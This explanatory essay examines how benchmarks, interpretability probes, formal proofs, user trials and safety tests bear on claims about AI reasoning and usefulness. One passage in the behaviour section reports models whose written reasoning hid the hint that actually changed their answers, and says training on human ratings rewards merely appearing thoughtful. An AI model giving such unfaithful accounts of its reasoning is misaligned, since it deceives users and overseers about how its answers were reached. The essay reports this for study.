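Mitchell complains that this kind of back-and-forth is rare in AI, but her own work has been part of one. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem. One kind uses strings of letters, as in "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" The rule is to replace the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet, so the answer is pqrt. The web contains many such puzzles, and GPT-3's training data certainly included the alphabet in its usual order.

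Martha Lewis and Mitchell therefore changed the alphabet, shuffling the letters in some problems and replacing them with symbols in others. Suppose the new order begins m, q, a, t, z. If mqa changes to mqt, then qat should change to qaz. The rule is the same, but familiarity with the usual alphabet no longer helps. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) also describes a comprehension check in which the model had to give the successor of a letter in the new alphabet. Without this check, a failure might have meant only that the model had not taken in the new order.

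People solved the altered problems about as well as the originals, while the GPT models did substantially worse. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives average accuracies of 75.3% for the 136 human participants, 48.8% for GPT-3, 35.0% for GPT-3.5 and 45.2% for GPT-4. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar result for a different puzzle, in which moving the blank in a grid of digits from its usual corner made little difference to people but worsened the models' performance.

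Webb and his colleagues replied with a performance explanation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argue that problems with a shuffled alphabet require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models were known to do badly. When they let a model run code to do the counting, its results improved. This is good evidence that difficulty with counting caused many of the failures on the problems they tested, but it explains the trouble with the digit grids less easily. Letting the model run code also meant that they were testing a model with a tool rather than a model alone.

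The original finding largely no longer holds for newer models. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five of them 1,200 problems each in a shuffled alphabet. Half the problems used neighboring letters, and the other half used letters two positions apart, which requires more counting.

| | Neighboring letters | Two positions apart |
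|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People, in an earlier study | – | 51.5% |

Given the results from Long and colleagues, the failures of 2023 can no longer be cited as proof that language models cannot make analogies. The results are weaker evidence that models can, because the study used one shuffled alphabet and an existing benchmark, and a model may have been trained on similar problems. Long and colleagues also warn against treating success as evidence of general reasoning ability.

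On the harder problems, Qwen3.8-27B got 62.7% right overall but only 3% of those that required finding and replacing a wrong letter in a sequence. A person who knows the order well enough to continue a sequence can usually spot a letter that doesn't belong. Qwen3.8-27B may therefore have learned several separate procedures, although accuracy figures alone cannot confirm this.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

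Mitchell's group went further and asked models to state the rule they were using. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, where a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. Each puzzle tests a simple concept such as "inside" or "horizontal". The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, a Claude model and a Gemini model, all leading reasoning models at the time, and gave the same puzzles to people.

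When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the other cases, a model's rule either did not fit the examples or fit them through an unintended feature. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3 stated a rule that did not fit the examples but happened to produce the right answer. Gemini's rule relied on the numerical values of the color codes.

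If a hypothetical model solved 80% of the puzzles, only about 56% of its attempts would combine a right answer with the intended rule. Accuracy alone would then overstate how well it had grasped the concepts. But the comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the models received the grids as arrays of numbers while people saw colors. For a solver given only numbers, a numerical rule that fits every example is a reasonable inference, though a poor guide to how the solver will do on the next puzzle about horizontal shapes.

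A model could also make up its stated rule after producing its answer. The researchers found that the rules almost always described the grids the models produced, including the wrong ones. The rules are therefore useful evidence, though weaker than examining the computation directly.

The models did badly when they received the puzzles as images instead of numbers, though they sometimes stated the intended rule and only misjudged the size of the grid. Scoring only the final grid would miss these correct rules, just as it would miss the wrong rules behind correct answers in the text version. OpenAI has since reported near-perfect accuracy on a later set of ARC puzzles, but accuracy alone does not show whether its newer models find the rules that people find.

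### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known dispute over reasoning began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which Apple researchers tested models that write out long chains of thought before answering. They used four puzzles that come in any size, so that they could raise the difficulty without changing the logic. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

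Shojaee and colleagues gave puzzles to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without long chains of thought, and to OpenAI's o3-mini. A program checked every move. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain puzzle size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well under their output limits. Giving the models the solution procedure did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

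Lawsen (2025) soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, much of which Claude Opus wrote. Its decisive objection is that the Apple team tested River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which has no solution, and counted these cases as failures. The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* drops them.

Lawsen's other main objection is that a full solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, far more than the models could write out. Some models wrote that they knew the pattern and would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones, although he acknowledges he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate.

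But length limits cannot explain the collapse at eight or nine disks. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, an output limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to list the moves for 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move came at around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. A model that stopped to save space would have left a correct but unfinished list.

A simpler explanation is that small errors accumulate. The table assumes that a solver has the same chance of getting each move right, independently of the others:

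| Disks | Moves | Perfect solution at 99% per move | Perfect solution at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A solver with a steady 1% error rate would seem to collapse between five and ten disks, although its reasoning doesn't change. All-or-nothing scoring can create an apparent breakdown, just as it can create an apparent new ability. Shojaee and colleagues turned off random token sampling in DeepSeek-R1, and the collapse remained. That rules out unlucky random choices as the main cause, but a model that always picks its most probable token can still pick a wrong one.

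*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep long answers from causing failures, it asked the model for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous one had reached. The model still failed consistently at about eight disks or more. Letting two copies of the model take turns made the results worse, because they often made legal moves back and forth without progress.

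The results on River Crossing were very different when the test used only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It had the most difficulty with four and five pairs and a boat for three. This is probably because a boat for four lets two pairs cross and one pair come back, and a solver can repeat that step until everyone is across. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle needs.

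These results support a narrower conclusion than either title suggests. The reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long exact procedure in writing, even when given the procedure, and output limits were not the only cause. The Apple team's River Crossing results are much weaker evidence. The models it tested mostly failed the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 moves, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with it in the replication. However, the replication ran only ten trials per configuration, and Gemini may simply have been better at the puzzle than the models the Apple team tested.

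Whether the Hanoi failures count against reasoning depends on which ability "reasoning" refers to. A programmer who writes a correct sorting program but makes a mistake when sorting 1,000 names by hand knows how to sort but lacks the patience to do it manually. But the Hanoi program is a textbook exercise, so a model could write it from memory. Shojaee and colleagues compare giving a model tools to letting a student use software to do integrals, when the teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student understands the method. This is a fair reason to forbid tools when the claim is about unaided reasoning, but a poor one when it is about what a user can get done.

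The broad claim about fundamental barriers now looks much less plausible, since a general-purpose model solved a famous open research problem within a year. The narrower weakness lasted longer, as GPT-5 still did noticeably worse without tools on BeyondBench's computer-generated puzzles, which include the Tower of Hanoi.

### Looking inside the model

Puzzles only let researchers infer how a language model works from its answers, but researchers can also inspect the model directly. They can record every number it computes and change any of them, which nobody can do with a human brain. However, it is difficult to know what those numbers represent.

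One method uses a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's internal activity (its activations) and tries to predict something from it. To look for beliefs, researchers run many true and false sentences through the model and record the activations x for each. A simple probe then learns weights w and a constant b for the formula:

estimated probability that the sentence is true = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

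The probe's input is the model's activations, not the sentence. If it accurately classifies sentences as true or false, the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but that information need not be about truth.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how one set of such probes failed. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that classified sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" as true or false with high accuracy, but none of their sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the level of guessing. A probe that had learned only whether words usually go together would fail in the same way.

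Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

| Condition | What it requires | Why it is not enough, or hard to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about facts the model should know | "True and easy to check online" may fit the test sentences just as well as "true" |
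| Coherence | Related sentences get consistent values, and rewording makes no difference | "Believed by most Westerners" can be coherent too |
| Uniformity | The same representation works across subjects | In one study, the pattern for truth differed between positive and negated sentences about cities |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Nobody knows the model's whole procedure, so the expected effect is often unclear |

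Coherence is easy to define precisely. If a probe assigns "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should assign "Paris is not in France" a probability of 0.1. A value of 0.7 for the second sentence would mean that the probe is measuring something other than belief, or that the model has no settled belief.

To test whether a model uses a supposed representation, researchers change it while the model is running and see whether the model's answers change as expected. This is fairly simple for grammar. A model that has just read "People" will probably continue with "are", and changing its internal marker from plural to singular should make "is" more likely. Beliefs are harder to test because their effects depend on other things, such as the model's goal. True beliefs would help a model whether its goal was to inform or to deceive, but it would write different sentences in each case. In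 one test, researchers reverse the activations that seem to encode whether a statement is true, then ask the model whether it is true. If the model's answers get systematically worse, it was probably using those activations.

Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet illustrates how such evidence builds up. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature, or internal pattern, that researchers there found responding to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures. It responded most strongly only to that bridge, so it was not a general marker for bridges or landmarks. The researchers then forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, and the model, when asked about its physical form, replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

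The feature responds to many different descriptions of the bridge, which shows that it carries information about the bridge. Raising it to ten times its normal maximum shows that it can change what the model writes, but that level is far outside ordinary operation. We would have better evidence that the model normally relies on the feature if switching it off made the model worse at answering ordinary questions about the bridge.

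### Can behavior alone be evidence?

Critics of AI hype often warn that good behavior is not evidence of understanding without a theoretical reason to expect understanding, such as a connection between the system's words and things in the world. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, the philosopher Rushing (2024) uses probabilities to argue that this rule leads to absurd results.

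Suppose someone follows the rule and considers a system that may or may not have such a connection, which philosophers call grounding. The table gives that person's probability that the system understands language in each case (the figures are invented):

| | Grounded | Not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Fails the test | 0.6 | 0.1 |

A pass raises the probability in both columns, as most people would expect. But under the rule, the result should make no difference overall when nobody knows whether the system is grounded. Suppose that, after a pass, the person puts the chance of grounding at 25%. The probability of understanding is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 0.45. For a failure to give the same probability, the chance of grounding would have to be 70%, since 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. Failing the test would therefore have to be evidence that the system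 is grounded. Rushing remarks that, by the same logic, a trash can that fails to answer questions would become more likely to be grounded.

The argument works against the rule as a general principle. It does not affect someone who is certain that a system has no grounding and that understanding requires grounding, because no behavior could change that person's view. It is also less convincing against the softer rule that behavior is only weak evidence, which Rushing also rejects. A critic who thinks that grounding is very unlikely, and that passing a test means almost nothing without it, can without contradiction raise the probability of understanding by only a percentage point or two after a pass.

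Rushing proposes that evaluators list the mechanisms that could have produced a behavior, judge how likely each one is, and update those judgments when a system does something unexpected. This again uses the likelihood ratio, with probabilities estimated from theories of cognition. It also means cognitive scientists should sometimes revise their theories in response to what models do.

*Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) makes the best recent case that outputs alone cannot support claims that a model understands or reasons. Konigsberg traces the problem to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether they can pass for human in conversation. In Konigsberg's view, this also committed the field to counting only behavior as evidence. But the same output can come from reasoning, memorization, superficial cues or other mechanisms,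 which will behave differently in new situations. Turing had argued that we judge other people by their behavior too. Konigsberg replies that with people we also have evidence from shared biology, evolution and childhood development, which we lack for machines.

A test score can leave out a lot about how a model reaches its answers. When researchers added one irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems, the accuracy of some earlier models fell by more than 20 percentage points. Asking models to show their reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because the explanation is also model output and may not describe how the model reached its answer. In one study, models changed their answers after a hint that a professor favored a particular one, but their written reasoning did not mention the hint. Training on human ratings makes such explanations weaker evidence because it rewards models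 for appearing thoughtful.

Konigsberg wants AI research to follow psychology, which for decades studied only observable behavior and then began to test theories about inner processes. In a 1971 experiment, people judged whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. Their response times rose by about one second for every 60 degrees of rotation, as if they were turning the object in their minds at a steady speed.

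This example also shows a weakness in the argument. Response times and the effects of irrelevant sentences are both behavior. Konigsberg sensibly counts tests of this kind as evidence about process, but then the mistake is to rely on a single accuracy score, not to use behavioral evidence. Success on freshly generated problems like BeyondBench's makes pure memorization very unlikely, although a large enough table of stored answers could in principle pass any finite test. Inspecting the model becomes more important when the remaining explanations predict the same behavior.

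Functionalists, who define a mental state by what causes it and what it does, can accept most of this. They hold that a table of stored answers does not understand, because it has the wrong internal organization. But if a model's internal states play the same role that concepts and beliefs play in people, nothing more is needed for understanding. Beckmann and Queloz develop a version of this view in which understanding consists in grasping connections. They distinguish three levels: connecting different descriptions of one thing, connecting facts about the world, and finding a principle that unifies many facts.

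Their evidence for the third level includes an effect called grokking. Some networks first memorize their training examples and then, much later in training, abruptly begin to solve new ones. Their internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as if a short rule had replaced a long list of memorized answers. Grokking is hard to reconcile with the idea that prediction training can produce only memorized fragments, but it does not show how often leading models rely on such rules.

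A skeptic may object that a feature can track the Golden Gate Bridge without being about it, just as the height of a mercury column tracks temperature. Beckmann and Queloz cite two replies: that the feature plays a causal role in how the model talks about the bridge, and that training selected it for doing so, which gives it a function it can fail to perform. On this account, a model that uses the feature to describe its own body is making a mistake, and only something that represents the bridge could make that mistake. Neither these replies nor further experiments on the model's internals are likely to persuade people who think that being about something requires direct contact with the world.

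Beckmann and Queloz think that sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside memorized text and crude shortcuts in the same model. Evidence of understanding therefore has to be specific to a task. A model might do arithmetic with a general procedure but answer a legal question by recalling a similar case, so finding the arithmetic procedure would be no reason to trust the legal answer.

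## What do solved problems and finished work prove?

We can accept that a model solved a problem without knowing how the model works. A new proof is unusually good evidence of capability. If the problem really was open, no training set contained the answer, so the model can't have memorized it, as it may have done with many benchmark questions. If the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check it, so readers don't have to trust the developer.

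### How a program checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write for other mathematicians and skip steps that an expert can fill in, but a formal proof has to include every step. To show in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the writer has to supply the number whose double is the sum and cite the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules, and anyone with the files can rerun the check.

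Human review is less dependable. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reports that in 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. A formal check confirmed it only in November 2026. When the startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

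A careless or dishonest writer can leave gaps in a Lean file by typing "sorry" in place of a missing step or adding a convenient assumption as an axiom. Both are easy to search for. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, noze's commentary on an OpenAI release, found neither in the ten main files.

Checking that the formal statement matches the original conjecture is harder. The kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning unnoticed. noze describes the result as "a theorem that is true and off target". People still have to read the statement, which is easiest when it is short and uses standard definitions.

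A certificate may also cover less than the paper that comes with it. In early December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere in topology but not in smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof that one such space exists. One is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the certificate does not establish the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many.

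### Three proofs from late 2026

In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a very short time, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than in the worst case. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. The journalist 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension, using a newly constructed auxiliary equation.

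OpenAI obtained the proof on October 18 and had a Lean version the next day. The model also wrote the ordinary-language proof. People had posed the conjecture and developed the surrounding theory, and outside experts advised OpenAI on how to release the result. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data", which other people still have to turn into understanding.

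The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which became a theorem in November, is about the limits of quantum computers. It concerns polynomials p that take a string of bits and return a number between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit measures how much p typically changes when that bit flips. If p has degree d and variance Var(p), the theorem states that:

largest influence of any bit ≥ poly(Var(p) ÷ d)

Here "poly" is some fixed polynomial. So if p has a low degree and varies noticeably, at least one bit must have a noticeable effect by itself.

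The result applies to quantum computing because when a quantum computer reads its input T times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can imitate it by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit until the rest hardly matter. For yes-or-no questions on most inputs, a quantum computer therefore can't use exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, stresses that this doesn't end the case for quantum computers, since it only rules out speedups that most experts had not expected. An attempted proof he blogged about in 2019 turned out to be wrong, but the new one has a complete Lean formalization.

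People played a larger part in this case, but accounts differ on how large. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), credits the company's own research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, with finding the proof. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) credits David Turturean, who used that system. The four outside researchers, whom neither company paid, worked through the proof with help from Anthropic's public models and wrote an explanation for other specialists. Lean can be used to confirm the theorem, but not to determine who deserves credit for it.

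The third proof settled the invariant subspace problem. A rotation of ordinary space moves most lines but leaves its axis in place. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (a relative of ordinary space) similarly maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the one containing only zero. On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published that month by the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The formal check is especially valuable because the mathematician Per Enflo had posted a manuscript in 2023 arguing for the opposite answer.

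Some mathematicians are less impressed by counterexamples than by proofs of general statements. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports that when an AI found a counterexample to another famous conjecture, about polynomials, Andrew Blumberg remarked that machines are good at checking large numbers of candidates. This is a fair point about polynomials, which a computer can try one after another. It applies much less to the invariant subspace problem, where someone has to prove that a single operator fails for each of infinitely many subspaces.

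### How many problems did the model fail to solve?

A checked proof is nearly conclusive evidence that a model can solve at least one problem of a given kind, but calculating a success rate also requires counting the failures. In May 2026, OpenAI's general-purpose model solved a famous geometry problem from a collection of Paul Erdős's problems on which the company was testing it. A success rate would require the results for the whole collection. These results are easier to account for when the list of problems is set in advance. For a challenge called First Proof, experts chose ten research problems, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* describes running a model on all of them.

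The best public figures come from OpenAI's October 6 release of results on 372 open problems. OpenAI counted 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems OpenAI had tried at about 4,000.

| | Number | Share of problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | about 4,000 | 100% |
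| Results released | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solutions | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, which shows how much the rate depends on which problems are counted. A rate of 6% on major open problems is still astonishing, since most mathematicians never solve one. The results without certificates were less secure. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics. They also note that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

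The cost of a solution also depends on how many attempts fail. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. Each full solution took about 17 attempts, so if a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, a solution cost perhaps $1,700 to $17,000, which is still cheap. Other results took far more computation. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company set agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others after hearing rumors that two had been solved. The agents reached their solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow with a million-dollar prize, after 88 hours, and checking it in Lean took another 17.

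It is also worth confirming that a problem was really open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but according to AIChief, the model had found solutions already in the literature. The geometry proof of May 2026 was new, but the mathematician Melanie Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that very similar ideas had appeared in earlier work that the proof did not credit. A model can therefore find a new answer while relying heavily on ideas from its training data, much as human mathematicians rely on earlier work.

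### Does the skill carry over to work that no program can check?

In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) asked what the October release implied outside mathematics and complained that OpenAI had not explained its procedure. He thought the system might be a step toward general intelligence, or might only be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where programs can check the answers. He also complained that nothing was known about the failure rate. That seems too strong, given the figures on attempted problems, but his question about generality is a good one.

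Automatic checking makes even an unreliable system useful. Suppose a system writes 1,000 proofs and 90 are correct. The proof checker Lean rejects the other 910, and the user keeps the 90 correct ones. Now suppose the system writes 1,000 business plans, 90 of them good, and a human reviewer accepts every good plan but catches only nine in ten of the bad ones. The reviewer accepts 90 good plans and 91 bad ones. The system has the same success rate in both cases, but its output is much less useful in the second.

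OpenAI's October 26 announcement included the local smoothing proof and a result in theoretical physics, which were checked in different ways. 杨 reports that the mathematics had passed Lean's checks, whereas the physics result went to a group of experts, including Nobel laureates, for review.

Quanta Magazine's November 2026 report *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* describes the search for elliptic curves of high rank, a task that suits machines well because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at another solution, x = 1.29, y = 0.383, and repeating such steps gives infinitely many solutions that are fractions. The rank is roughly the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate all the others,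 and this curve has rank 1.

Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. A mathematician can check the new record by putting the 32 solutions into the equation and calculating that they are independent. But the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. More records like this would not settle that question, because a curve of rank 32 could exist whether or not there is a limit.

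Even within mathematics, a correct proof may not give people the understanding they wanted. Aaronson (2026) wrote the day after the October release that hardly any human had yet understood the new proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on one of the problems but found the paper on it impossible to read without AI help. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen acknowledged that a proof in his specialty had passed Lean's checks but added that this "doesn't give me any understanding".

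### Finished work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as designing a product or animating a video. No program can check this work the way Lean checks a proof, so people compare it with what a human professional delivered. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

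The lowest and highest of those percentages correspond to about 6 and 99 acceptable results. The margin of error on the higher figure is about six percentage points, so luck can't explain the rise, although larger budgets and better software around the models may account for some of it. The results are strong evidence for a general claim about self-contained freelance projects, but weaker evidence about jobs, because the benchmark excludes projects that require teamwork or talking with the client. The leading models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

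TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn introduced in October 2026, measures how well models and human experts choose which experiments to run, a skill that people often considered especially human. In each of its eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model or human expert designs the experiments and draws conclusions, while the same coding agent runs them for everyone. This is a good control because a model might otherwise win just by programming faster.

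Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. To get equally far, the best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as Claude Opus 5.5. They found that models' efficiency with compute had doubled about every three months since December 2025. By that trend, the best model of ten months earlier would have needed roughly four times as much compute as the experts.

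Beating the best of several experts is a demanding standard, so the result seems to be good evidence that models can plan experiments well once they have a goal. But eight tasks are a small sample of AI research, and the testers chose them. TasteVal does not test whether a model would choose a question worth studying, a task that takes up a good part of a senior researcher's time.

### Do people benefit?

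Developers often use results like these to suggest that customers will save time or do better work. That is a claim about people using a model, and it also depends on how long they spend writing instructions, checking the output and fixing it. Suppose a task takes h minutes by hand, and the model's result is acceptable with probability p. Using the model costs c minutes for instructions and checking, and after a failure the person does the task by hand. The expected time is:

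c + (1 − p) × h

The model saves time only if instructing it and checking its work take less time than its success rate multiplied by the time a person would need to do the task. For a one-hour task, that limit is about 25 minutes at a success rate of 41.3%, and a minute and a half at 2.5%. The benchmark estimates the success rate, but only observing people at work can show how long the instructions and checking take.

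*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sorts evaluation methods by the questions they can answer. A benchmark can show how often a system gives an accurate answer, but finding out whether AI assistants improve the quality of work requires studying their use in practice. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a workplace study in which employees with AI tools took on a wider range of tasks and found their work more intense and fragmented. An organization that looked only at the tools' abilities might have expected to save time. Both papers argue for more evidence of this kind but supply little of it themselves.

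The most reliable way to get such evidence is a randomized trial, in which researchers randomly assign who uses the model or which tasks it is used for. Without randomization, people who choose to use the model may differ from those who don't, or people may use it only for tasks that suit it.

A medical trial shows that people using a language model can do much worse than the model does alone. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 1,298 people read descriptions of medical problems and were asked what the cause might be and where to seek help. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Users often left out important details and did not always pick up a model's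 right suggestion. Newer models may ask better questions, but only another trial with people would show whether that is enough.

The best-known trial in software is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to shorten the work by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. The tools are long out of date, so the 19% figure no longer applies, but the misjudgment is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

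METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and described its problems in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers returning from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect. Many programmers said they withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore probably missed some of the work where AI helped most, and METR thought the true benefit was likely larger.

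Time saved is also only one outcome. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The lower scores should probably concern an employer who expects the same people to maintain the program, though they might not matter to one who just needs it today.

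As fewer people agree to work without AI, trials with an AI-free control group will get harder to run. Researchers could instead compare a new model with last year's, which more people would accept. That would measure how much the newer model adds, but not how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

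## What can tests show about safety?

A trial of usefulness can focus on averages, because a tool that saves time on most tasks is worth having even if it sometimes fails. Safety claims, however, are often about things that should almost never happen. If a developer claims that a model never gives instructions for building a bomb, one conversation in which it does refutes the claim, but a million harmless conversations do not prove it. They do limit how often the model can plausibly fail, and that limit is easy to calculate.

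### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a model fails on each request with probability p. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, a service that handles ten million requests a day could still fail up to 10,000 times a day.

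| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day within the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and a model that never fails would produce the same test results. But small tests easily miss rare failures. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, yet at 10 million requests a day it would fail about 1,000 times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how harmful the failures are, which could range from rude replies to working instructions for a weapon.

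How much a single failure matters depends on the wording of the claim. One failure in 3,000 trials disproves the claim that a model never does something, but it raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from 0.1% to 0.16%. A developer who publishes a rate and a bound therefore makes a claim that can withstand a single failure, and gives customers more information than one who says "never".

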